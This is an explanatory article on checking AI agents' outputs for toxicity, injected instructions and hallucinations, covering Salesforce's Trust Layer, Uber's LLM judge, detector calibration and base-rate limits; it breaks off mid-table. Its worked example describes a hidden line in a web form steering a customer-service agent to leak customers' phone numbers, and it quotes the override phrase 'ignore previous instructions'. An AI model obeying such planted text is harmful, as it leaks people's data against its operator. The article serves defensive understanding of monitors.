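# Checking an AI agent's output for toxicity, injected instructions and hallucinations before release, and why such checks cannot give a guarantee

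## What happens between the model's answer and the user

An output check is an automatic test that a company runs on what an AI system has produced, before anyone reads it or acts on it. Companies today mostly use these checks on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services. A language model has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another, starting from a text called the prompt. The answers are fluent and often correct, but nothing in this process prevents an answer that is abusive or false, or that serves someone other than the company running the system. Companies install output checks to catch such answers.

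An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools as well as write text. A tool is any function that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as querying a database or sending an email. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, the software makes the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at the business software company Salesforce, contrast agents with older chatbots, which follow a prewritten decision tree and fail when a customer's message fits none of the branches.

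Suppose a firm that sells laboratory freezers has an enquiry form on its website. A stranger uses it to ask whether there is a discount on forty freezers delivered by March. An employee then asks the firm's customer-service agent to deal with the newest enquiry. The agent fetches the text of the form from the customer database, searches the firm's documents for the price list and delivery terms, and drafts a reply. Depending on the firm's setup, the draft goes to the employee for approval or straight to the stranger.

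The draft could be toxic, which in this field means hateful, abusive, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful by some stated list of categories. It could also contain a hallucination, a statement that the model presents as fact although it is false or has no support. If the reply offers 15 per cent off and no document mentions a discount, the model has hallucinated the offer. Groundedness refers only to whether the documents given to the model support a statement, so a reply that faithfully copies an outdated price list is grounded but wrong. Salesforce has defined hallucination both with and without reference to sources. *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* defines it as false, misleading or fabricated information, while the developer guide *Trust Layer* applies the word to responses without a basis in fact or in existing sources.

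Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not authorise. Unlike toxicity and hallucinations, it needs an attacker. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in data that the agent reads. The stranger might add a line to the comments field of the freezer form, asking the agent to include the names and phone numbers of the firm's last ten customers in the reply. The employee who asked for the draft has done nothing unusual and may never see that line. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in the text of a CV that a language model will score. *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, from the security firm PromptArmor, describes web enquiry forms as a way for planted text to reach Salesforce's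 agents.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one stream of text. An NCSC expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Salesforce's security department also acknowledged, in an older white paper on language-model risks, that the internal workings of these models offer no certain way to prevent the attack. The remaining defence is therefore to place checks around the model.

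### One request through the Einstein Trust Layer

Salesforce sells customer databases and agents that work on them, under the name Agentforce. A set of protections called the Einstein Trust Layer sits between those agents and the language models. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, describes how a request passes through this layer. The freezer enquiry can follow the same path.

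The system first assembles a prompt in the background from a description of the agent's role, the firm's rules, and company data relevant to the case. Salesforce calls the last part dynamic grounding. For the freezer firm, it would include the enquiry, the customer's record if there is one, and the passage of the price list on bulk orders.

Next, software masks the assembled prompt by looking for personal data and replacing it with placeholders, so that the stranger's name becomes something like NAME_1. Salesforce finds this data with pattern matching and machine learning, according to its training unit *Follow the Prompt Journey*. It keeps a record of what each placeholder stands for. The masked prompt then goes to an outside model, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, under contracts that forbid the provider to store it.

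According to Härtfelder, a "Reasoning Engine" checks the model's answer for toxicity, possible injection attempts and consistency of content. The system replaces the placeholders with the real data only if the answer passes. An audit trail records every step, including which agent used which data and which action it triggered.

In this simple account, one component runs three checks and withholds the answer until all three succeed. Salesforce's own documents support parts of it.

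### Where Salesforce's own account differs

The sources agree most closely on toxicity. According to Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, machine learning models score each response in five categories (violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm) and combine the results into one score between 0 and 1. Unmasking comes afterwards, as in the heise article. Jessop (2025), in *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now*, reported that customers could not switch off response scoring, whereas prompt scoring was still a beta feature that an administrator had to activate.

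Salesforce's accounts differ on whether the Trust Layer blocks toxic replies. In the training unit, it returns the score with the response to the application that asked for it, and Salesforce described the same arrangement to developers in 2023. Under that design, the application decides how to handle a high score. Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, a unit about customer-facing marketing agents, states that the Trust Layer blocks a hateful or profane reply. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* says only that harmful responses are "detected and flagged". The behaviour may differ between products. A firm that needs toxic replies blocked, not just scored, would have to test its own installation.

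The two accounts differ more clearly on prompt injection. Härtfelder puts the check after the model. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a detector that gives probability scores to user prompts, so that the system can step in before a prompt reaches the agent or the model. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* also places detection at "user input". PromptArmor found injection detection among the Trust Layer's settings as an optional beta feature. The developer guide lists toxicity detection on the model's output but no injection check there.

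The difference matters for the freezer firm because the employee typed only a harmless request to answer the newest enquiry. The planted line came in with the form when the agent fetched it. A detector that scores only the employee's words will miss that line, however good it is. Salesforce may well run its detector on the whole assembled prompt, including the enquiry, but neither description makes clear what counts as user input.

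Some of the company's wording could support heise's version. The older white paper mentions screening responses for toxicity "and any irregularities", and *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* announces better injection detection in the same sentence as a scan of both prompts and responses. One protection on the output side is also clearly meant to counter injection. PromptArmor reports that when an agent's reply appears in the Salesforce web app, the software removes every web address that the customer has not listed as trusted, which blocks one way of smuggling data out. But this filter only covers links, so it would not catch ten phone numbers in plain text.

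Härtfelder presents masking as a standard step for agents, but *Follow the Prompt Journey* and a companion unit, Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, both carry the notice that masking "is currently disabled for agents". Salesforce explains in *LLM Data Masking* that masking slowed the agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent needs to see an account's details to find similar accounts. Masking is still available for features such as suggested replies, where an employee decides what to do with the model's draft.

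For agents, the masking and unmasking steps in the heise account therefore appear to be skipped. Salesforce is inconsistent on this, however, since its unit on marketing agents describes the Trust Layer masking card numbers and addresses before each prompt is sent. PromptArmor advises customers to turn masking on as a defence against injection, because a model that never receives a phone number cannot encode it into a malicious link. The advice is sound, but it helps only where masking runs. Masking also would not prevent the simplest version of the freezer attack, because the model could copy ten placeholders into its reply and the unmasking step would turn them back into ten real phone numbers.

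Part of the confusion probably comes from the age of the design. In the worked example in Salesforce's training course, a human service representative receives a suggested reply and can accept, edit or ignore it. The developer guide recommends that a person check responses in most cases, and reminds customers that they remain responsible for whatever they send. When an agent answers by itself, nobody checks the response before it reaches the user, so more depends on the automatic checks.

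### What the Atlas Reasoning Engine does

The "Reasoning Engine" in the heise article is presumably the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which runs Agentforce agents. Gupta's *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* describes the engine's job as orchestrating actions, so checking text is at most a small part of it.

In the sequence Kharrat and van Leuken describe, the engine first matches the incoming message to one of the jobs the firm has defined, such as order management. It then sends a language model the instructions for that job, the list of available actions and the conversation so far. The model returns an action, a request for more information or an answer. If it returns an action, the engine runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the request is complete, when no suitable action remains, or when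 the engine reaches its limit on model calls. For the freezer enquiry, this might mean one round to fetch the form, another to search the price list and a third to write the reply.

Just before the reply goes out, the engine runs what Kharrat and van Leuken call the grounding check. It checks that the response is based on information from the agent's actions or instructions, follows the firm's guidelines, and stays within the scope of the job. This is the nearest match to heise's "content consistency". Kharrat and van Leuken's sequence has no step for toxicity or injection. When Nyberg and Mui discuss the engine's security in *Inside the Brain of Agentforce*, they cover authentication, access rights and a phased release, but do not mention either kind of screening.

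Gupta's article defines a reasoning engine in general as a component that applies logical rules, domain knowledge and data. Atlas combines fixed rules with calls to a language model. In an architecture guide to the version released in February 2026, Salesforce calls the engine a "state machine executor", meaning a program that moves through a plan of defined states according to fixed rules. Whatever the firm has written as code runs the same way every time. But the guide also lists eight situations in which the engine calls a language model, and one of them is validating groundedness, so a language model is checking text that a language model wrote.

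In its descriptions of the grounding check, Salesforce gives no error rate or threshold and does not explain what happens to a reply that fails. Customers write the script that the platform executes, but they cannot inspect the engine themselves because Salesforce has deliberately made it inaccessible to them.

The mismatch most likely arises because the heise article merges separate parts of the system into one. Toxicity scoring belongs to the Trust Layer, injection detection runs before the model, and the grounding check is part of the engine. Härtfelder may equally have learned of something that Salesforce has not published. A buyer who read only the press account would expect an injection check on finished replies, but Salesforce does not clearly promise one in its technical documents.

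### Four places to put a check

Where a check runs determines what content it can examine. Microsoft's documentation for its agent platform distinguishes four positions: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. Microsoft offers checks at the two tool positions only for agents, and only as previews.

| Position | What passes there at the freezer firm | What a check could find |
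|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request to answer the newest enquiry | A direct injection or abuse typed by the employee |
| Tool call | The agent's proposed database query or email, before anything runs | A query for ten unrelated customers |
| Tool response | The text of the enquiry and the price list, on their way to the model | The line that the stranger planted |
| Final output | The draft reply | An insult, an invented discount, leaked phone numbers |

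The model produces only the tool call and the final output, so only checks on those two are output checks in the strict sense. A check on a proposed tool call is an action check, and a check on the text about to reach the reader is a final-answer check. A Microsoft specification for controlling agents at run time makes finer divisions, listing eight points that include the agent's start and shutdown and the moments just before and after each call to the model. Salesforce sells something close to an action check as a separate security product, which lets customers write policies that block an agent's request for an unusually large amount of data or for restricted fields.

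A check only flags a response, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens next. The mildest consequence is a log entry. Salesforce's audit trail keeps the prompt, the unfiltered response and the toxicity scores, which helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't protect the user who has already received the message. Blocking the response protects the user, but if the check is mistaken, a customer who wanted forty freezers gets no answer and may not ask again.

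Software can also repair the text. Microsoft describes a groundedness service that marks the unsupported parts of a response and, if the developer chooses, returns a version with those claims removed or rewritten. Or the system can discard the draft and have the model write another. Retrying is easy, but if the system keeps going until a draft passes, any bad draft that gets out will be one the detector cannot recognise.

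The remaining option is to hand the case to a person. OpenAI recommends pausing an agent for human approval before actions with side effects, such as cancellations and edits, and Salesforce lets customers set rules for transferring conversations to staff. How practical this is depends on how often the checks flag a case and how many of those flags are false.

### Checks that are themselves estimates

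Härtfelder ends by questioning whether the multi-stage checks will work reliably in practice, because hallucination checks rest on probabilistic models too, and masking protects only the data that the software recognises as sensitive.

Salesforce's documents show that its checks for toxicity, injected instructions and hallucinations all produce estimates. The toxicity scan returns a confidence score, which the company describes as the probability that the content is inappropriate. The injection detector also returns probabilities, and the grounding check, which looks for hallucinations, is a call to a language model. The system or its owner then treats each estimate as a yes or a no, but none of the three checks establishes that a reply is harmless, accurate or free of injected instructions.

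Salesforce told heise that its customers' agents had completed 2.4 billion units of work. A unit could be, for example, a finished chain of reasoning or a successful call to another system. Not every unit ends in a message that somebody reads, but at that scale even a very rare mistake will happen many times. When a firm uses one statistical model to check another, the protection it gets depends on how often the second model is wrong and whether it tends to be wrong about the same texts as the first.

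## How a detector turns text into a decision

A detector is the part of an output check that evaluates the text. Most detectors compute a numerical score and flag the text if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The kinds of detector differ mainly in how they compute the score.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest detector is a list of rules. Software searches a draft for forbidden words, or for patterns such as sixteen digits in a row, which could be a card number. OpenAI's package of ready-made checks includes such a filter for web addresses. A rule needs no training and always gives the same result on the same text. The main drawback is that lists of known attacks have difficulty with new ones, as Axelsson (2000) described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A rule against the word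 "ignore" would stop a planted line that begins "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker could write "disregard" instead. The rule would also stop a customer who asks the freezer firm to ignore an earlier email.

Similarity search compares meanings instead of words. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software stores the vectors of known good and bad examples and looks for the ones closest to the new text's vector. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Disregard what you were told" and "ignore previous instructions" should have vectors close to each other even though they share no words. But a similarity of 0.8 is not a probability, and somebody has to find by trial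 the value that separates good texts from bad ones.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled good or bad. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a comparison of injection detectors, includes a very simple classifier that looks only at which words a text contains and how often. Training gives every word a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The comparison also covers DistilBERT and DeBERTa, small language models that take word order and context into account.

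Such a model splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector. Several layers of calculation then adjust every vector in the light of the others, so that "ignore" gets a different vector in a command than in an apology. The last layer produces one number for "injection" and one for "harmless". If d is the first number minus the second, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

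*Prompt Injection Guardrail*, a small classifier that an individual developer published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, can distinguish requests that a word list might confuse because they both contain "ignore". It scores an order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) above 0.99. A request to ignore an earlier question about Python and help with JavaScript scores about 0.002.

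An LLM judge is a language model that receives the text together with written criteria and returns a verdict. Changing what it looks for only takes a new prompt, whereas a classifier would need new training. To get a score, the software commonly either reads the probability the model gave the token for "unsafe" or asks the model to state its confidence. Judges are usually slow. OpenAI measured a median latency of about 1.5 seconds for its Prompt Injection Detection check with the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, and about 4 seconds with gpt-5. An agent that makes twenty tool calls would wait for the check at least twenty times.

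### Why Uber chose a language model

Engineers at Uber had to choose between these designs for a check on their customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, which compares each request to an agent, and each reply from it, with a written description of the agent's purpose. The check on replies is meant to stop unsafe content, leaks of confidential information and claims to abilities that the agent does not have.

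The team considered four designs and graded them as follows.

| Design | Classification performance | Performance on new agents | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Low | Low | High |
| Classifier trained on each agent's examples | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Similarity search, with an LLM for unclear cases | High | High | High |
| LLM judge alone | High | High | Low |

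Similarity search was the fastest, but it needed a maintained set of examples for every agent and handled unfamiliar requests poorly. The trained classifier did well on the agents in its training data and worse on others. The combined design got the same performance grades as the LLM judge but required Uber to run and maintain two systems, so the LLM judge won on simplicity. Pal and colleagues publish only grades for this comparison, not error rates, so it is weak evidence that language models are the most accurate detectors.

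Uber wanted 90 per cent of calls to the judge model to finish within 100 milliseconds, but models behind an outside company's interface could not consistently meet that limit. Among five models that Uber could run itself, the smallest approved only 49 to 67 per cent of legitimate requests. Uber picked Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99 to 100 per cent of them in a median of 95 milliseconds. This model also let through 15 per cent of a general set of hostile requests, the highest share of the five, but Uber accepted more missed attacks in order to turn away fewer customers.

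The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on its instructions. Given only a general description of the agent, the judge approved 25.0 per cent of the messages it should have blocked. A carefully revised list of what the agent may do reduced this to 4.7 per cent, with almost no change in false alarms. With only a list of forbidden things, the figure was 49.0 per cent, mainly because the judge accepted requests that were harmless but outside the agent's job.

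These tests cover users who attack or misuse an agent directly, but not indirect injection. Persona Guardrail also does not inspect the tool calls an agent makes before replying. Pal and colleagues report that in production the system wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent and wrongly allows less than 2 per cent.

### Measuring the errors

To measure a detector, a tester needs cases with known answers. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes each case as a text with a note of which checks it should trigger. The tester runs the detector on the cases and counts four outcomes. In Uber's test with the revised list, the judge correctly blocked 949 messages, failed to block 47 that it should have, wrongly blocked 36 and correctly approved 968. Testers calculate the standard measures from these counts.

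| Measure | Formula | Uber's result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | bad texts flagged / all bad texts | 949 / 996 = 95.3% |
| Miss rate | bad texts not flagged / all bad texts | 47 / 996 = 4.7% |
| False positive rate | good texts flagged / all good texts | 36 / 1,004 = 3.6% |
| Precision | bad texts flagged / all texts flagged | 949 / 985 = 96.3% |

Recall is calculated only from bad texts, and the false positive rate only from good ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on the share of bad texts in the test. About half the texts in Uber's test were bad, and the same judge would have much lower precision on traffic that was nearly all good.

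Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a different task, deciding whether an agent on a phone has completed its job. Six judging methods each voted, and the number of votes for "completed" served as the score. Requiring three votes gave a precision of 90.0 per cent and a recall of 93.3 per cent. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1 per cent and lowered recall to 67.4 per cent.

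A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums it up in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(bad score > good score) + ½ P(bad score = good score).

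A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC covers all thresholds, but a company runs its check at a single threshold, usually one that gives few false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, also reports recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, because a system that screens every tool output handles far more harmless outputs than injected ones. The study picks the threshold on the same harmless texts that it uses for the test. It notes that this makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because a company has to set its threshold before it sees the texts it will screen.

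A threshold that suits one detector may be useless for another. The default threshold is 0.6 for Mend's injection classifier, 0.7 for OpenAI's check and 0.8 for a judge from the software company Guardrails AI. These defaults can't be used to rank the three by strictness, because each applies to a different scale. Retraining a model can also change its scale. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times with different random starting points and chose the best threshold for each version on a separate set of examples. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

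### When a score of 0.7 means 70 per cent

A score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance that the text is bad only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 70 per cent of the texts scoring 0.7 are bad, and likewise for every other score. A detector can rank texts perfectly without being calibrated. If it gave every bad text 0.52 and every good text 0.51, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but its scores would be wrong as probabilities.

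Testing calibration is easy in principle. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it takes only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgment for each example, which most benchmarks already contain. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. As the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the tester groups answers of similar confidence into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. In the common version that weights each bin by its size,

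ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied this measure to language models that had to decide whether some 1,400 texts were harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst, with an error of 0.368 overall and 0.730 on harmless texts, most of which it wrongly flagged. Hu also tested gpt-4.1-mini, the default model in OpenAI's injection check. Its error was 0.146, which means its confidence was off by about 15 percentage points on average, though on a different task from spotting injections. Confidence estimates from specialised safety models can also be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable estimates than a rival design.

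This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce with temperature scaling, in which the tester divides the difference d from the earlier formula by a fixed number T, chosen using labelled examples. If T is 3, a difference of 6 becomes 2 and the score falls from 0.998 to 0.88. Hu found that this cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size without changing any verdict.

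The verdicts stayed the same because Hu's models chose the more likely answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds, rescaling does change verdicts. A text with a difference of 2 scores 0.88 before scaling and 0.66 afterwards, so a company with a threshold of 0.7 would block it before scaling and release it afterwards. Anyone who recalibrates a detector therefore also has to choose the threshold again. Temperature scaling also doesn't help a detector tell good texts from bad ones, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

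Another problem with the confidence a model states in writing is that most of the scores are nearly the same. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for 91 per cent of its answers on one large set of questions. In the phone-agent study, judges could choose high, medium or low confidence, and they chose high for 95 to 100 per cent of their verdicts. When nearly all scores are equal, moving the threshold changes either almost none of the decisions or almost all of them. Hu found that written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, but that token probabilities were better at picking out the answers most likely to be wrong.

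OpenAI's injection check outputs a score from 0 to 1, which OpenAI describes as the confidence that the agent's action does not fit the user's request. OpenAI publishes no calibration results for the check, so a user has no grounds for treating a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability.

### Reading OpenAI's benchmark

The newest version of OpenAI's results table for this check covers 1,486 attack cases and only 97 harmless ones. Of the attacks, 949 come from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents handle email, banking, travel and chat while attackers plant instructions in the data. The other 537 come from OpenAI's own synthetic conversations. All the harmless cases come from AgentDojo.

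The default model has an AUC of 0.9865. Its precision is 0.9986 at a recall of 95 per cent, so nearly every case flagged in the test was an attack. These figures suggest a nearly perfect detector, but the last column lists its recall as 0.0000 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which would mean it caught virtually no attacks at that setting.

This is partly because there are only 97 harmless cases. One per cent of 97 is less than one case, so a single false alarm puts a detector over the limit. The column therefore measures how many attacks the detector can catch without raising any false alarms.

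The detector probably caught none of the attacks within the limit on false alarms because many scores were tied. Precision is exactly 0.9986 at recalls of 80, 90 and 95 per cent, as if one threshold served for all three. This would happen if at least 95 per cent of the attacks shared the same top score with a few harmless cases. No threshold could then catch any of those attacks without also flagging the harmless cases. OpenAI does not publish the individual scores, so this is an inference, but it fits what other researchers have found about confidence scores that models write out as text. The gpt-5 version apparently had more varied scores, since it caught 58 per cent of the attacks within the same limit even though its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.9931.

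The published precision also implies that the check raised two false alarms. At 95 per cent recall, it catches at least 1,412 of the 1,486 attacks. With two false alarms, precision would be 1,412 / 1,414, or 0.9986, whereas one would give at least 0.9993 and three at most 0.9980. Two out of 97 is a false positive rate of about 2 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 7 per cent.

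The precision figure looks impressive mainly because 94 per cent of the test cases are attacks, so a check that flagged everything would score 0.94.

In an older version of the table, from OpenAI, the same default model had a recall of 0.986 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent on 500 attacks and 500 harmless cases, all synthetic. A software update, OpenAI's *Making evals multi-turn. Updating PI sys prompt*, then added the AgentDojo cases to the benchmark, and the recall fell to 0.000. If the updated table pools both sets, it includes 597 harmless cases, so the 1 per cent limit allows five false alarms, but the published precision of 0.995 implies seven or eight. The small sample therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the check also missed the limit with six times as many harmless cases. Its false positive rate was only slightly too high, at about 1.2 per cent, but the recall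 still fell to zero because the scores were tied.

The three tables do not show that the check became worse, because OpenAI changed both the judge's instructions and the test cases. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, from the developer Mozilla.ai, treats two detector scores as comparable only if the dataset, labelling, measure, method of setting the threshold and test software are all the same. OpenAI's tables do not meet that standard, even though they cover a single product.

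### A million tool calls

Suppose a company runs this check on a million tool calls a day and 100 of them result from an attack. The 100 is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary business traffic. With a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent, a typical day would look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
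| Harmless calls | about 20,000 | about 979,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 20,100 alarms, 95 are real, or fewer than 1 in 200. The false positive rate has a wide margin of error, but most alarms would be false anywhere within it. About 1 alarm in 33 would be real at a rate of 0.3 per cent, and about 1 in 740 at 7 per cent.

The general rule behind this calculation is Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A:

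P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B).

Let A be "this call is an attack" and B "the check raises an alarm". If b is the base rate, the share of all calls that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

When attacks are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is almost 1, so false alarms far outnumber real ones unless the false positive rate f is also tiny. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, f would have to be about 1 in 10,000. A test with 97 harmless cases is too small to show whether a detector comes close to that rate.

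People tend to overlook the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it. He then applied the argument to intrusion detection, imagining a computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system much more than the detection rate does.

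Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the same effect in AI agents. One of their detectors, which examined the record of an agent's tool calls, had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2 per cent of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each correct one. They also reviewed eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. None of the eleven varied that share to measure performance when attacks are rare.

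Precision also depends on how much of the harmless traffic resembles attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only that proportion, precision moved between 0.039 and 0.117. Shire and Kim found that a detector with excellent results on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts chosen for their security-related subjects. A company whose customers often write about passwords and account access should therefore expect more false alarms than a general benchmark suggests.

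The base rate also affects what a calibrated score means. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half attacks. A score of 0.7 then means a 70 per cent probability that the text is an attack. In traffic with 1 attack per 10,000 calls, the same score means a probability of about 0.02 per cent, if attacks and harmless calls look the same as they did in the test. A company can correct for this only if it knows roughly how common attacks are.

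Whether 20,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If people review them at one minute each, the work would take more than forty full-time staff every day. Reviewers would probably stop paying attention long before false alarms reached that number. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. If the software blocks flagged calls automatically, false alarms interrupt users' tasks instead. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, a task with twenty tool calls has about a one in three chance of being wrongly interrupted, assuming that the errors are independent.

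A check with poor precision can still be worth using. In the example, the check raises about 210 false alarms for each attack it catches, so blocking makes sense if a successful attack does more than 210 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked call. That is very likely true for a payment of $100,000 to a stranger, but probably not for a search of a public price list. The company could run the check only on the more dangerous tools, which would reduce false alarms and might keep most of the benefit.

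A company could also send the flagged calls to a second detector. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 attacks and 400 harmless calls would remain flagged, and nearly 1 alarm in 5 would be real. But missed attacks would double, from about 5 to 10. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is doubtful when both detectors are language models, because a harmless call that resembles an attack may well trigger both.

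## Detecting toxic language

A check that receives only the finished reply works better for toxic language than for hallucinations or injected instructions, because toxicity is usually visible in the text itself. Anyone can see what is wrong with "you are an idiot" in a reply from the freezer firm without the price list or the customer's file. But an invented discount looks just like a real one, and a list of ten phone numbers may be the result of an injected instruction or exactly what the employee asked for.

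Checking replies also avoids blocking people just for what they wrote. A filter on incoming messages may block a furious customer who writes that he could kill whoever packed his freezer, although the agent would probably have answered with an apology. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) found that input filters made models that handle images and text refuse many more harmless requests. The paper's alternative predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer will be harmful. It detected harmful content about as well as existing methods and refused far fewer harmless requests. This result supports judging the answer instead of the question, but it isn't evidence for any particular text filter, because the method doesn't read the finished text.

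### What counts as toxic

Detectors do not share a definition of toxicity. Each works from its own list of categories. Salesforce uses six:

- hate, which concerns protected characteristics such as race or religion
- identity, which covers negative content about any personal attribute, protected or not
- violence
- physical harm, including unsafe advice and encouragement to self-harm
- sexual content
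- profanity

Microsoft's four categories are hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. None covers profanity as such, so a swear word aimed at nobody may count as toxic for one company and not for the other.

Both lists mostly leave out ordinary rudeness. A reply like "We already answered that, read the email again" could lose the freezer firm a customer, but it isn't hateful, violent, sexual or profane.

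Polite advice can be dangerous without being toxic in any way a detector could recognise. If the agent recommends the wrong storage temperature for a vaccine, people may come to harm. A classifier would need information about vaccines to detect this under Salesforce's physical harm category. The error is factual, so only a comparison with a reliable source would reveal it.

Whether a text is offensive sometimes depends on the reader, which affects the labels that classifiers learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In the 2019 study, annotators who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were less likely to label it offensive. In the 2022 study, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in insults against Black people and more in ordinary African American English. A classifier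 trained on such labels reproduces its annotators' judgment, including their prejudices.

### Likelihood and severity

A toxicity score can express either how likely a text is to be toxic or how toxic it is. Salesforce's scores express likelihood, according to its *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*. A detector of this kind could give a mild swear word 0.99, because it is certainly profanity, and a veiled death threat 0.55, because the wording is ambiguous. A company that blocks everything above 0.8 would block the swear word and release the threat.

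Such scores are easy to misread. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) gives customers a sample database query that finds all responses with a violence score of at least 0.8. These are the responses that the detector most confidently classed as violent, which are not necessarily the most violent ones. Salesforce adds to the confusion by describing a score of 1 as "the most toxic" in its training material.

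Some systems predict how severe a response is separately from whether it is safe. The model in *BingoGuard* (2025) labels a response safe or unsafe in one task and assigns it a severity level from 0 to 4 in another. Such a model can be wrong about the level as well as the label.

### Salesforce's detector

Salesforce combines a rule-based profanity filter with a classifier trained on more than 2.3 million texts. The classifier is built on DistilBERT, a small language model that researchers also use to detect injections. The rules can catch listed swear words every time, but the classifier is needed to recognise hate or threats that use no fixed vocabulary. Salesforce's description does not explain how the two results are merged or give a recall or false positive rate.

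The detector scores both prompts and responses, giving each category a number from 0 to 1 and the whole text an overall safety score. The categories vary between Salesforce documents. The training unit lists five, and Bhonsle lists eight, adding "toxicity" and "biased" to the usual six.

Developers also need to check whether a high overall score means a reply is toxic or safe. In Salesforce's training unit, an overall toxicity score of 1 is the worst result, while the data-quality company Validity describes an overall safety score on which 1 is the best. These may be two different scores, but a developer who confuses them would block harmless replies and send toxic ones.

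Along with the scores, the software returns a yes-or-no flag named isDetected. According to Salesforce, "true" indicates high confidence that the text is toxic. If the flag is "false", "it doesn't necessarily mean there isn't toxicity", only that the model did not detect any. This wording suggests a high threshold, which would produce few false alarms but miss more toxic text. Salesforce also warns that the detector has difficulty with region-specific language and asks developers to specify the user's locale.

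### Microsoft's severity settings

Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and the customer chooses the grade at which blocking starts. In June 2026, its documentation labelled these settings the wrong way round.

| Setting | What the filter flags | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | "Least restrictive" |
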